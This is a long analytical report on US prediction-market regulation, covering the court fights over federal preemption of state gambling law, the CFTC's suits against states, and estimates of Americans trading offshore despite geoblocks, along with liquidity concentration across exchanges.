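Federal law can displace state law even without a clause that expressly does so. Field preemption applies when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it has left the states no room to regulate it. Conflict preemption applies when a company can't obey both federal and state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do.

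The result of a field preemption argument depends on how broadly a court defines the field. The Third Circuit majority defined it as trading on licensed exchanges, which federal law clearly covers. Roth thought this was only part of futures trading, too narrow a field to displace the states' long-standing power over gambling. Courts normally presume that Congress left such powers alone unless it clearly intended otherwise. The majority answered that the statute's text overcame any such presumption, and that states have traditionally regulated gambling within their borders, not across state lines. Roth replied that New Jersey was claiming authority only over bets made in New Jersey.

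The Ninth Circuit accepted that federal law occupies the field of swaps on licensed exchanges, but it found that Nevada's law is aimed at unlicensed betting. Congress had written in 1978 that states should have "the primary responsibility" for deciding which forms of gambling are legal. Both courts' rulings on whether federal law occupies the field therefore depended largely on whether they considered the contracts swaps.

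Conflict preemption could become more important because the facts have changed since the early rulings. CFTC rules require exchanges to give traders impartial access, and Kalshi argued that shutting out Nevadans would violate those rules. The Ninth Circuit was unconvinced because other regulated companies in Nevada used geoblocks, a company of Kalshi's size could manage the cost, and there was no evidence that the CFTC would punish an exchange for obeying state law.

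In November the CFTC told exchanges not to block individual states, so an exchange can now point to a federal demand that conflicts with a state's. The states can answer that the CFTC created the conflict after losing in court, and that the impartial-access rule doesn't require what the agency says it does. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so judges are free to agree with the states. Manatt's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Casts Uncertainty Over Prediction Markets for Sports Event Contracts* lists the weight of the CFTC's interpretations as an open question.

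### The split between the courts

The table compares the four appeals rulings.

| Court | State | Result | Are sports contracts swaps? | Does federal law displace state gambling law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit, April | New Jersey | 2–1 for Kalshi | Yes | Yes, by field and conflict preemption |
| Ninth Circuit, August | Nevada | 3–0 for the state | Probably not | It would for swaps, but probably not for these contracts |
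| Sixth Circuit, September | Ohio and Tennessee | 3–0 for the states | Kalshi has not shown that they are | No, even if they are swaps |
| Fourth Circuit, November | Maryland | 2–1 for the state | Majority judges gave different reasons | Kalshi was not entitled to an injunction |

The Third Circuit read the definition as broadly as its words allow and left any absurd results for the agencies to fix. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged that the words could have that meaning but chose a narrower one in light of the long history of state gambling law. The Third Circuit's reading stays closer to the text, but the Ninth Circuit's better explains why nobody treated the CFTC as a gambling regulator for more than a decade after Congress passed the law.

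Judges have found the question close. In April a panel of the Sixth Circuit refused Kalshi temporary protection but described the arguments as "largely in equipoise (if not favoring Ohio)", according to Law360's *Where the Preemption Fight Over Prediction Markets Stands* (2026). By September the court was unanimous against Kalshi. It has since declined to rehear the case, and no judge asked for a vote on doing so, according to Tupikova's *Sixth Circuit Denies Kalshi Rehearing in Ohio, Tennessee Cases* (2026).

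The Fourth Circuit's two majority judges reached the same result for different reasons (Tupikova (2026), in *Fourth Circuit Refuses Kalshi Injunction Against Maryland*). Kalshi told Reuters that the decision showed "there is no unified coherent legal argument against prediction markets" (Raymond (2026), in *Kalshi loses bid to prevent Maryland from policing prediction market*). That fairly describes the reasoning, since the Ninth and Sixth Circuits also disagree about what would follow if the contracts were swaps. But this disagreement does little to help Kalshi in the states concerned, which may enforce their laws in the meantime whichever reason is right.

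### The states' tools

States say they are protecting their residents and their licensing systems. The Tennessee Attorney General (2026) argues that Kalshi sells the same products as FanDuel, DraftKings and BetMGM, which need a state licence, pay state taxes and must follow consumer-protection rules. An exchange that avoids those obligations has an advantage over those companies.

A cease-and-desist letter takes a state the least effort, and it can work without a court order. The Third Circuit noted that one of Kalshi's trading partners refused to list its contracts in New Jersey because of a similar letter. States have also sued exchanges in their own courts. K&L Gates' *2026 Mid-Year Prediction Market Report* (2026) records that Washington sued Kalshi in March and won a preliminary injunction in state court in July. Wisconsin sued Kalshi, Robinhood, Coinbase, Polymarket and Crypto.com.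 New York began actions against Coinbase and Gemini, and sued Kalshi on 31 July. Native American tribes, which have their own rights to regulate gambling on tribal land, have brought separate cases in California, New Mexico and Wisconsin.

These suits can leave an exchange facing contradictory orders, as happened in Michigan. A state court told Kalshi to cancel certain trades involving Michigan residents. On 14 July the CFTC used emergency powers to order Kalshi to honour the same trades. According to K&L Gates, Kalshi reportedly told the Michigan court that it had already complied with the state order before the CFTC issued its own. The traders on the other side, who may have lived anywhere in the country, had no say in either decision.

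Minnesota passed a law banning prediction markets. A federal judge blocked it on 27 July, finding that the platforms faced a threat of irreparable harm. A day later, another federal judge refused to stop Wisconsin from enforcing its existing gambling law. The judges may simply have disagreed, since the two states are in different circuits and neither circuit's appeals court has ruled. But a ban written for prediction markets is probably easier to challenge than a general gambling law, because courts deciding whether federal law occupies a field look at what the state law targets, and Minnesota's targeted the exchanges.

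Criminal charges are the most severe tool, because they can threaten a company's executives personally. Utah used them in October.

### The CFTC's suits against states

In early 2026, the CFTC supported the exchanges in cases to which it was not a party. On 2 April, it and the Justice Department sued Arizona, Connecticut and Illinois. CBS News' *Some states want to regulate prediction markets. Should the feds let them?* put the number of states sued at nine when the agency sued Kentucky in June. The CFTC has since sued Utah, and also Louisiana over a shutdown of prediction markets there, according to The Defiant's *Kalshi Loses Maryland Sports-Betting Appeal in Split Ruling* (2026).

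The CFTC has therefore sued at least 11 states. K&L Gates lists ten states up to June: Arizona, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Wisconsin, Michigan, Minnesota, Rhode Island, New Mexico and Kentucky. Its list also includes states where the CFTC tried to join an existing lawsuit, and counting those brings the total to at least 12.

These suits have had mixed results. The federal government won its first injunction on 5 May, in Arizona, but a judge in Wisconsin denied its request for one. K&L Gates lists no injunction rulings up to late August in the suits against Connecticut, Illinois, Rhode Island, New Mexico or Kentucky. The table shows the main injunction rulings, including those in cases that exchanges or states brought.

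| State | Latest reported ruling | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Appeals court upheld Kalshi's injunction, April | State can't enforce against Kalshi's sports contracts |
| Arizona | Federal government won an injunction, May | State can't enforce, but the ruling conflicts with the later Nevada decision |
| Minnesota | Federal judge blocked the ban, July | State can't enforce the ban |
| Nevada | Appeals court upheld the end of Kalshi's injunction, August | State can enforce against sports contracts |
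| Ohio | Appeals court upheld the refusal of an injunction, September | State can enforce |
| Tennessee | Appeals court cancelled Kalshi's injunction, September | State can enforce |
| Maryland | Appeals court upheld the refusal of an injunction, November | State can enforce |
| Michigan | Federal judge refused Polymarket US an injunction, June | State can enforce |
| New York | Federal judge refused Kalshi an injunction, July | State can enforce, and has sued Kalshi |
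| Wisconsin | Federal judge refused the CFTC an injunction, July | State can enforce |
| Washington | State judge granted an injunction against Kalshi, July | State is enforcing |

The law in Arizona is especially unsettled. The judge there followed much of the Third Circuit's reasoning, but Arizona is in the Ninth Circuit, which has since rejected that reasoning. Both sides had agreed in May to pause the case until the Ninth Circuit ruled on the Nevada dispute.

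The federal government's involvement has made the fight harder for the states, which must now defend themselves against the Justice Department as well as the exchanges, but it hasn't given the exchanges a new legal argument. The CFTC supported Kalshi in both the Ninth and Sixth Circuits, and both courts ruled unanimously against Kalshi.

### Utah and Nevada

Utah bans almost all gambling, so an exchange can't comply with state law by getting a licence. In late October, the CFTC sued to stop Utah from applying its gambling laws to Kalshi. A day later, Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two co-founders with felonies (Vladeck, 2026, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*). The order may matter because federal courts are usually reluctant to interrupt a state prosecution that has already begun.

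Kalshi has since reportedly withdrawn its sports contracts from Utah, and prosecutors have reportedly dropped the charges. If Kalshi withdrew in exchange for an end to the prosecution, Utah got much of what it wanted without winning the preemption argument. No appeals court had ruled on the question for Utah, and the federal government was already suing on the exchanges' side. Even with a good chance of winning an appeal, the founders had reason to settle because they would have faced a felony trial first.

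The withdrawal is hard to reconcile with the CFTC's instruction to stop blocking users in individual states. Kalshi could cite the charges to justify an exception, but that would weaken its claim that it can't leave a state without breaking federal rules, since it would be arguing that it had left this one legally.

Nevada took the slower route, through regulators and civil courts. The federal trial judge there protected Kalshi in April 2025. That October, the same judge refused to protect Crypto.com after concluding that its sports contracts weren't swaps. The judge later withdrew Kalshi's protection for the same reason. Nevada sued Kalshi in February 2026, after the appeals court declined to step in, according to Brassil's *Kalshi Sued by Nevada After Ninth Circuit Clears the Way*.

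By August, Nevada's Gaming Control Board had spent months trying to enforce injunctions that barred Kalshi and other platforms from taking bets (Kiowa County Press, *Ninth Circuit win for Nevada over Kalshi*). That month, the Ninth Circuit ruled against Kalshi, Crypto.com and Robinhood (Nevada Gaming Control Board, *Ninth Circuit Rules in Favor of Nevada*, 2026). The board reportedly says that unlicensed venues are now restricted in the state. Polymarket US had already excluded Nevada by April.

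Unlike Utah, Nevada wants betting to take place, but only through companies it licenses. Its casinos have a commercial interest in that restriction, and their trade association joined the case on the state's side. An exchange could in principle return to Nevada by getting a gaming licence, whereas in Utah it would need a change in the law or a victory in court.

The immediate result for customers is much the same in both states. A licensed American exchange has to work out where customers are and turn some Americans away, as an offshore exchange is supposed to do with all Americans.

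### The Supreme Court

Disagreement between appeals courts is one of the main reasons the Supreme Court takes a case. *The Preemption Gap In Prediction Market High Court Petitions*, by Garman, a lawyer at the firm Withers, reports that the Court received three petitions after the Third and Ninth Circuits disagreed. Garman warns that the justices couldn't use one of the three to decide whether the exclusive-jurisdiction clause expressly displaces state law. That could leave the dispute only partly resolved. All three petitions were still pending on 9 November, when Vladeck wrote that the Court would have to take up the question, perhaps in its current term.

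In a brief filed on 7 December, three days after the CFTC finalised its public-interest rule, Kalshi accepted that the appeals courts are split but asked the Supreme Court to let lower courts consider the new rule first (ReadWrite, *Kalshi concedes circuit split but asks Supreme Court to wait*, 2026). According to Yang's *Kalshi Asks Supreme Court to Delay Review of Prediction Markets Case*, the rule explicitly puts sports contracts under federal jurisdiction.

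The Supreme Court has reasonable grounds to wait. The Ninth Circuit relied partly on a ban that the CFTC has now replaced, and no appeals court has considered the new rule. Congress also authorised the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission to define "swap" further, so a rule made under that power might carry more weight than the agency's arguments in court. A decision based on the old rules could be out of date by the time it was issued.

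The states can reply that the main questions are about what Congress meant in 1974 and 2010, and a 2026 rule can't change that. The Sixth Circuit would allow state enforcement even if sports contracts were swaps, so a new definition wouldn't end the split. Delay also benefits Kalshi, which has lost three of its four appeals but can keep selling sports contracts wherever no court or prosecutor has stopped it.

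Even a short wait could delay a decision until 2028. The Court usually has to accept a case by mid-January to hear it in the current term, which ends next summer.

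## How traders reach venues that block them, and how many do

Americans probably still do a large part of the trading on Polymarket's offshore exchange, which has barred them since 2022. The best available estimate puts their share of its volume at about 30%, although Polymarket's licensed rivals paid for the study. The exchange generally doesn't check who its customers are, which lets barred customers in and makes every estimate of their share rough.

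### Why an address block leaks

Polymarket's geoblock checks only the IP address, which a virtual private network (VPN) can disguise by routing a user's traffic through a computer elsewhere, so that the website receives that computer's address. WIRED's *Americans Are Trading Billions of Dollars on Polymarket's Banned Offshore Platform* (2026) notes that Polymarket's terms of service forbid VPNs, but such a rule is hard to enforce. An exchange can block addresses known to belong to VPN companies, but those companies can switch to new ones, and a strict filter also turns away permitted customers who use a VPN for privacy.

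Polymarket's offshore exchange generally doesn't make customers give a name, prove where they live or pay from a bank account. A bank or stockbroker would require all three, and any of them could expose an American who had disguised their internet address. On Polymarket, people trade from a crypto wallet, which holds the keys to their money and which anyone can create without giving a name. They pay in a cryptocurrency that moves without a bank, so no bank or broker can refuse an American. Allium, a company that analyses blockchain data, argues that the block does little for this reason, according to CoinDesk's *Americans traded $571 million on Polymarket politic bets despite U.S. ban* (2026).

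Wallets are not fully anonymous. Each trade appears on a public ledger under the wallet's address, and anyone who connects the address to a person can see everything that person has done with the wallet. Many people also buy their cryptocurrency from companies that check identity, which leaves a trail for investigators. But investigators have to follow that trail one wallet at a time, after the trades have happened, while a geoblock is supposed to stop everyone it covers before they trade.

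### What an identity check adds

An identity check would reveal that a trader whose connection appears to come from Spain has an American driving licence. It also makes a ban last longer, because a person can replace a wallet in moments but can't easily replace a legal identity. If the exchange keeps the records, a regulator can find out whom to pursue.

Researchers can learn more about where Kalshi's traders live than about where Polymarket's do. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) used anonymised records from Kalshi of its trading before the 2024 election, and could match 99% of the traders to the voting results of their home zip code. Allium had only public wallet data, and could tie about 6% of the wallets in Polymarket's political markets to a country.

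Barred traders can also get past identity checks by using an account in someone else's name, but they must then trust that person with their money, which is a much bigger obstacle than needing a VPN.

An offshore exchange has commercial reasons not to add checks. The Digital Chamber lists faster sign-up and greater privacy among the features that set offshore exchanges apart from onshore ones, so checks would deter some permitted customers. If Americans do 30% of the trading, an effective check would also remove up to 30% of the volume the exchange can charge fees on.

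### When crossing is worth it

Whether someone bothers to get around a block depends on what they gain by it. As an illustration, suppose a user crosses when

*B* > *C* + *q* × *F*

where *B* is the extra value of a year's trading offshore compared with the best legal alternative, *C* is the cost of getting in, *q* is the chance of a penalty and *F* is its size.

In an invented example, an American would pay up to $150 a year (*B*) to trade contracts that no licensed exchange lists. The VPN, transfer fees and time cost $60 (*C*). There is a 1% chance (*q*) that the offshore exchange detects the VPN and the trader loses a $2,000 balance, which is an expected loss of $20. The total cost of $80 is less than the $150 benefit, so the trader uses the offshore exchange. Policy could change that decision. If a licensed exchange listed most of the same contracts, *B* might fall to $50 and the trader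 would stay onshore. Raising *q* to 5% would also be enough, because the expected loss would rise to $100 and the total cost to $160. An identity check raises both *C* and *q*.

Much of the cost is the same for everyone, but the gain grows with the amount traded. Someone who trades a tenth as much would gain $15 and risk a $200 balance, so they have no reason to cross. Someone who trades ten times as much would gain $1,500 at a total cost of $260. Heavy traders should therefore be the most likely to cross, and prediction-market trading is already very concentrated. Crane and Strumpf found that 0.2% of traders produced almost 79% of the volume in Kalshi's 2024 election markets. This makes it hard to tell from a dollar estimate how many people cross, and neither of the two main studies gives a headcount.

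The expected penalty for most users seems small. The CFTC's cases against Intrade and Polymarket targeted the operators. Its chairman, Michael Selig, told WIRED in May 2026 that he was willing to use the agency's powers abroad against bad actors case by case. WIRED found it unclear whether the agency would pursue Americans who used a VPN but otherwise obeyed the law. In the best-known prosecution of an American trader, a soldier was charged in April over the alleged use of classified information.

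The rule doesn't account for habit, or for people who obey a ban because it is the law, whatever they would gain by breaking it. Someone who set up a wallet and a VPN in 2023 has already incurred most of *C*, so a legal exchange that opens later has to offer more to attract that person than to attract a newcomer.

### Crane's estimate from trading hours and market choice

In June 2026, Harry Crane, a statistician at Rutgers University, published the first major public estimate of American trading offshore. It covers May 2025 to April 2026. Crane could not directly see where traders were, so he inferred it from the time of day they traded and the markets they chose. Americans trade more during American waking hours and care more about American sports than other people do.

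A made-up example shows how such an inference works. Suppose Americans do 60% of their trading in certain hours and everyone else does 20% of theirs then. If 32% of an exchange's volume falls in those hours, the American share *s* must satisfy 0.6*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*) = 0.32, which gives 30%. This estimate is sensitive to the assumptions. If everyone else does 25% of their trading in those hours, it falls to 20%.

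Crane estimates that Americans accounted for about 30% of the $55.6 billion traded on Polymarket's offshore exchange, or nearly $17 billion, with a range of $10.6 billion to $26.7 billion (19% to 48%). The American share of sports trading was about half.

Adding four smaller offshore exchanges (Opinion, Predict, Limitless and Myriad) brings the central estimate to $21.2 billion and the top of the range to $34 billion, according to BeInCrypto's *US Traders Fuel 25% of Tracked Offshore Prediction Market Volume* (2026). The bottom of the range stays at $10.6 billion, so the low estimate in effect counts no American trading on those four exchanges and is conservative in that respect.

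The study also estimates how much of Americans' own trading takes place offshore. Traders Union's *U.S. offshore prediction market activity reaches up to $34 billion, report says* gives this as 12.5% to 31.5%. Licensed exchanges handled $74 billion over the same twelve months, so the calculation is easy to repeat:

- Low: 10.6 ÷ (74 + 10.6) = 12.5%
- Central: 21.2 ÷ (74 + 21.2) = 22.3%
- High: 34 ÷ (74 + 34) = 31.5%

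The published range is therefore correct given its inputs, but it is calculated as if Americans made all onshore trades. Kalshi also accepts customers outside the US. If they accounted for a tenth of onshore volume, the range would rise slightly, to about 14% to 34%.

A larger uncertainty comes from how exchanges and researchers count volume. They can count a contract bought for 62 cents as 62 cents or as a full dollar, and they can count each trade once or once for each side. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) counts only what the person accepting an offer paid and finds $28.4 billion on Polymarket between January 2024 and March 2026. That is about half of Crane's base figure, over a period more than twice as long. These differences cancel out in a percentage if a study counts every exchange the same way. If the offshore figures included both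 sides of each trade and the onshore figure only one, the true range would be roughly 7% to 19%.

Reports of the study also disagree about the size of the offshore market. Chepkova (2026), in *The CFTC's New Rulebook Doesn't Reach a $34 Billion Offshore Prediction Market*, gives $93.9 billion, while Traders Union gives $85 billion. The lower figure fits better with the study's description of its central estimate, $21.2 billion, as 25% of offshore volume. The discrepancy doesn't affect the share of American trading that goes offshore, because that calculation doesn't use the total for all nationalities.

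The Coalition for Prediction Markets, an industry lobby, commissioned and paid for the study. Its members include Kalshi, Coinbase and Crypto.com, but not Polymarket. Crane, who sits on a CFTC advisory committee, kept editorial control. A high estimate helps the funders because it supports their case that strict US rules send customers offshore, and because it draws attention to a competitor. Still, Charles Martineau, a finance professor at the University of Toronto Scarborough who has studied trading on Polymarket, told WIRED that the estimate was imperfect but reasonable, and that finance researchers often rely on indirect measures like these.

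The method can overcount or undercount Americans. Canadians and many Latin Americans keep the same hours as Americans, and a basketball fan in Manila who trades during an American game looks American by both subject and trading hours. Such overcounting matters most in sports, where the estimated American share is highest. The method can also miss Americans who trade at night, run automated programs around the clock or prefer foreign subjects.

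The study's widely repeated projection that Americans could trade $133 billion a year offshore by 2030 deserves little weight, because it appears to assume that the split between onshore and offshore trading will not change. The current combined total is $159 billion, of which $21.2 billion is 13.3%. The projection is exactly the same percentage of the roughly $1 trillion that the brokerage Bernstein expects the whole market to reach by 2030.

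### Allium's wallets

Allium looked for signs of traders' countries in their wallets' blockchain activity, which a VPN doesn't disguise. CoinDesk reported in July 2026 that wallets Allium tied to the United States had traded $571 million in Polymarket's political markets over about a year. Wallets tied to Hong Kong came second, with $422 million.

Denk and Shehdula acknowledge in *US-linked wallets are the biggest political crowd on Polymarket despite being geoblocked* that this ranking covers only the roughly 6% of wallets they could link to a country. Dividing $571 million by 0.06 to estimate Americans' total trading in political markets, at about $9.5 billion, would be valid only if the other 94% of wallets had the same mix of nationalities and traded the same amounts. Wallets with a long history probably leave more clues, so the 6% may well be unusually active. Residents of some countries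 may also be easier to identify than others, which could change the ranking. The country tags can also be wrong, since an American who has moved abroad may still have a wallet that looks American.

The finding about what Americans trade is more useful because it compares groups within the same exchange. In political markets, geopolitics made up 46% of trading by American wallets and elections 16%, compared with 36% and 32% for all wallets on the platform. Of the twelve markets that American wallets traded most, the largest, at $20.8 million, was on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit, and five were on the war in Iran.

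Licensed exchanges mostly don't list contracts on wars, ceasefires or regime change, and until this month the CFTC's rules banned contracts involving war outright. Americans who want to trade these contracts have no legal alternative to going offshore, so *B* in the decision rule is high.

Americans who did get around the blocks were no better informed, on average, than other traders. In settled markets, American wallets had backed the winner 81.9% of the time, compared with 80.3% for everyone else. They sometimes made bolder bets. At one point 53% of their volume was on a US invasion of Iran, compared with 26% for other traders. Allium doesn't rule out that a few were trading on inside knowledge, which might not show up in an average.

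Crane treats an interest in American subjects as a sign that a trader is American, but the wallets Allium identified as American favored markets on foreign wars more than other wallets did. If the same is true of the wallets Allium couldn't locate, relying on market choice would lead Crane to miss some Americans in political markets. This would have little effect on sports markets, where the assumption is more plausible.

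Both studies found substantial American trading using unrelated methods, so the geoblock is unlikely to be keeping out nearly all Americans. But the studies don't confirm each other's totals, because Allium's $571 million covers only political markets and a small minority of wallets, which makes it compatible with any figure in Crane's range.

### Whether legal exchanges replace offshore ones

Kalshi's co-founder Luana Lopes Lara told the CFTC in April 2026 that restricting licensed exchanges without addressing offshore ones would move trading beyond the agency's reach. Chepkova reaches a similar conclusion from Crane's study, interpreting the rapid growth of licensed exchanges as a sign that legal access draws users away from offshore platforms. If so, providing legal access would be a good way to reduce leakage to offshore platforms. The main evidence is the study's totals for all nationalities.

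| Period | Onshore | Offshore | Offshore share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.6 billion | $14.2 billion | 84.4% |
| 2025 | $25.4 billion | $39.6 billion | 60.9% |
| May 2025 to April 2026 | $74 billion | $85 billion | 54% |

The dollar amounts for 2024 and 2025 are calculated from the reported shares of total volume, which was $16.8 billion in 2024 and $65.0 billion in 2025. They imply that offshore volume grew by 179%, matching the study's figure, and onshore volume by about 870%, close to the study's 866%. The onshore amount for 2025 also agrees with the CFTC's count of more than $25 billion.

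Other counts of the whole market are lower. *Prediction markets set for sharp growth in 2025, report says* (Mahasenan, 2025) reports that Foresight Ventures, an investment firm, put the market at about $9 billion in 2024 and projected $40 billion for 2025. The Block's *Prediction markets explode in 2025* (2025) counted more than $44 billion on Kalshi and Polymarket alone before the year ended. Foresight's figures are much lower than Crane's, but both show the market growing roughly fourfold.

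The offshore share fell because onshore trading grew faster. Offshore trading itself nearly tripled in a year, so the table shows no sign that traders left offshore venues in large numbers. Americans could still have left if foreigners supplied the growth, and Crane estimates the American share for only one period. But his range allows a rough test. His low estimate of American offshore trading in the year to April 2026 is $10.6 billion, while offshore trading worldwide totaled $14.2 billion in 2024. Unless Americans did at least three-quarters of that 2024 trading, their offshore trading has grown.

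Offshore trading has probably fallen as a proportion of what Americans trade. If Americans did a quarter of offshore trading in 2024, as Crane estimates for the later period, they traded about $3.5 billion offshore when licensed exchanges handled $2.6 billion. More than half of their trading would then have been offshore, compared with about 22% in the later period. At Crane's central estimate, the proportion fell unless Americans did less than about 5% of offshore trading in 2024.

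A falling proportion doesn't show that anyone switched. Most of Kalshi's growth since the start of 2025 has come from sports. Many of the new customers may have come from bookmakers, or may never have bet before, and would not have bothered to trade offshore. But offshore trading might have grown even faster if Americans had had no legal exchange, though nobody can observe what would have happened.

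The available data don't let researchers follow the same people across exchanges, which would settle much of this. Accounts on Polymarket's offshore exchange are public, but Kalshi's public trade records contain no user identifiers, according to *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*. Comparing the months before and after a change in the law can also mislead. Radde (2026), in *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July*, found that the increase on Kalshi and Polymarket came mostly from sports, so the effect of a busy sporting calendar could easily be mistaken for that of a new rule.

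Opinion, another offshore exchange, traded $23.2 billion between January 2024 and March 2026, not far behind Polymarket on the same count. But it had only about 247,000 active wallets, against Polymarket's 2.4 million, so it traded roughly eight times as much per wallet. Some of that volume may be wash trading, in which people trade with themselves to inflate activity. Opinion's growth therefore has little to do with whether ordinary Americans prefer a legal exchange.

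Polymarket US comes closer to a proper test because it offers Americans a legal exchange under the same name. In April 2026, about four months after it opened, its trading volume was $1.3 billion, compared with $9 billion on the offshore exchange, which bars Americans, according to Pew Research Center. If Americans did 30% of the offshore trading that month, they traded about $2.7 billion there, about twice as much as on Polymarket US. The comparison is unfair to Polymarket US, which had a waiting list until May, so figures from the second half of 2026 would be a better guide.

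A legal exchange can't replace offshore trading in war contracts if it doesn't list them. But Kalshi sells sports contracts in most of the country, and Crane still attributes about half of Polymarket's offshore sports trading to Americans. If he is even roughly right, missing contracts can't be the only reason Americans trade offshore. Some may value privacy, prefer an exchange they already know, or find better prices offshore.

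Legal exchanges therefore seem to have captured most of the new American demand without reducing offshore trading. Lopes Lara could still be right that tighter rules would drive customers offshore, but that warning is about people who trade onshore now. Many of them have never set up a wallet or used a VPN to trade, so moving offshore is harder for them than for the Americans already there, and a bookmaker may be a closer substitute than Polymarket.

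### States that exchanges have left

The fight between the exchanges and the states could provide better evidence. When a licensed exchange leaves a state, its customers there lose legal access while people in neighbouring states keep it. If offshore trading then rose in that state but not in neighbouring ones, that would be good evidence that people move offshore when they lose a legal option.

There seem to be no published figures on how many traders reach venues that block them. BeInCrypto reported in June that Polymarket US served more than 40 states and that a Nevada court had issued an injunction against the company, but not what its former or would-be customers in Nevada did next. That would be hard to find out with existing methods, because trading hours can't separate Nevada from California, which is in the same time zone, and Allium can't even place most wallets in a country. Surveys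 and Kalshi's records of customers who withdrew their money would be more promising, though neither would be easy to get right when the behaviour is barred.

The decision rule suggests the effect should differ between states. Nevada residents who lose access to Kalshi's sports contracts can use a licensed sportsbook, so an offshore exchange offers them little extra. People in Utah, which bans almost all gambling, have no legal substitute nearby. A larger share of Kalshi's former customers should therefore go offshore in Utah than in Nevada.

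Researchers may not have long to check whether offshore trading rises when a legal exchange withdraws from a state, because exchanges that comply with the CFTC's November instruction on state blocks will restore access where they had withdrawn it. Researchers could then check whether offshore trading falls when a legal exchange returns, if they can identify which wallets belong to people in those states.

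## How liquidity gathers on one venue and links to others

An American who gets past a geoblock still needs someone to trade with. This favours large exchanges, because an exchange becomes more useful to each customer as others join. DefiLlama's *Are Prediction Markets Still Hot?*, an analysis from the end of August 2026, tracked 116 prediction-market services and found that Kalshi and Polymarket's two exchanges handled 94.7% of the trading. It left out a few licensed exchanges outside the crypto industry, such as CME's.

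### Why traders attract traders

On any exchange, the best offer to sell is a little higher than the best offer to buy. The difference, called the spread, is a cost to anyone who wants to trade immediately. Market makers post many of these offers, buying and selling the same contract all day. One might offer to buy "yes" shares at $0.49 and sell them at $0.51, earning two cents on each share it buys and resells.

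*Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) describes the spread as payment for bearing risk. The price may fall while a market maker holds shares it hasn't resold, or someone with more recent news may trade with it before it can change its offers. With more customers, it can resell sooner and accept a smaller margin, and rival market makers arrive and undercut it. The narrower spread makes trading cheaper, which attracts more customers. The process reverses when customers leave.

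The effect is largest for big trades. Suppose two exchanges list the same contract, the midpoint between the best buy and sell offers is $0.50 on both, and someone spends $10,000 on "yes" shares.

| | Busy order book | Thin order book |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" shares on offer | 30,000 at $0.51 | 2,000 at $0.52, 3,000 at $0.54, 5,000 at $0.57, 10,000 at $0.60 |
| Shares bought for $10,000 | 19,608 | 17,483 |
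| Average price | $0.51 | $0.572 |
| Cost compared with buying at the midpoint | $196 | $1,258 |

The thin book costs this trader over $1,000 more. To break even, the trader needs the event to have a 57.2% chance of happening instead of 51%. Someone spending $6.50, the typical user's average trade on Polymarket's offshore exchange, would lose only about 12 cents more in the thin book.

Actual spreads vary with the contract's price. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) measured them in 600 Polymarket markets. For contracts priced near 50 cents, the typical spread was about 4% of the price, or two cents. For contracts under 10 cents, it was 13% to 18%, which is less than a cent on a five-cent contract. Dubach suspects that market makers charge more for long shots because they risk losing far more than they can gain, though the data can't rule out other explanations.

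Small traders may care little about liquidity. In *The Moat For Prediction Markets Is Trading, Not Pricing*, Gouker and Ramsey (2026) point out that Betfair offers good prices but has a fairly small share of the online betting market, while DraftKings and FanDuel dominate American sports betting without usually having the best prices. They attribute this dominance to marketing, bonuses and ease of use. Liquidity and marketing can both matter, since an exchange can attract small customers with advertising and market makers will follow to trade with them.

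A new exchange has neither group. It can use an automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price, so the first customer can trade without waiting for a second. The operator may lose money on it, but some formulas cap the loss in advance. Polymarket began this way and later moved to an order book. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), subsidizing trading through such losses is worth paying for while traders are scarce and becomes unnecessary once enough arrive.

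Established exchanges also pay for liquidity. Dalen (2026) notes in *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* that Kalshi has one programme for market makers and another that rewards traders for posting offers. Dalen warns that narrower spreads may not help everyone equally. When an inflation figure comes out, fast traders can act on it before slower ones react, even in a market that looked cheap to trade in a minute earlier. Dalen illustrates this with simulated markets, so the argument still needs testing on real trades.

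### How much trades where

By November 2026, Kalshi had far more trading volume than either Polymarket exchange. The table draws on DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Volume* (2026) and *Polymarket Trading Volume by Week or Category* (2026). It shows volume both at face value ($1 per contract) and in dollars paid.

| | April 2026, face value | April 2026, dollars paid | Latest 30 days, face value | Latest 30 days, dollars paid |
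|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | $14.8 billion | $5.5 billion | $114.8 billion | $25.4 billion |
| Polymarket (offshore) | $9.0 billion | $4.2 billion | $4.9 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Polymarket US | $1.3–1.6 billion, depending on the source | Not available | About $17 billion | Not available |

The latest 30-day period ends on 18 November for Kalshi and 28 November for the offshore exchange. The $17 billion for Polymarket US is an estimate based on its 11% share of all trading.

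Combos, contracts that pay only if several things all happen, make Kalshi's face value misleading. A combo that sells for three cents adds a dollar to face value. Customers spent $8.9 billion on combos in those 30 days, about a third of all the money they paid, but combos made up roughly 70% of face value. Kalshi appears 23 times as large as the offshore exchange by face value when combos are included, but it is about seven times as large by either face value or money paid when they are excluded.

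The same problem affects comparisons with bookmakers. Pew Research Center put combined trading on Kalshi and the offshore exchange at about $24 billion in April, and compared it with the roughly $14 billion a month that Americans bet with legal sportsbooks in 2025. The $24 billion matches the face-value figures in the table. Sportsbook totals count stakes, so a closer comparison is dollars paid, which came to $9.7 billion on the two exchanges.

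In April, Polymarket's offshore exchange traded about six times as much as Polymarket US, but by November Polymarket US was trading more than three times as much as the offshore exchange by face value. That lead may be smaller in dollars paid if Polymarket US sells many combos.

Some Americans may have switched to the legal exchange, which dropped its waiting list in May, but they probably don't account for the whole offshore decline. If Americans did about 30% of offshore trading in April, losing them all would have removed $2.7 billion a month, but volume fell by $4.1 billion. Polymarket had also begun charging fees on almost all its markets in late March, and the football World Cup lifted trading in June and July before the decline. Falling liquidity may have deepened the decline, since each trader who leaves makes trading a little more expensive for the rest.

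### Wash trading

Wash trading inflates both measures of volume. Suppose someone with two accounts passes 1,000 contracts between them 100 times. The exchange records 100,000 contracts traded, but nobody's position has changed. Traders may do this to earn rewards tied to volume, and an exchange may tolerate it because high volume attracts customers and investors.

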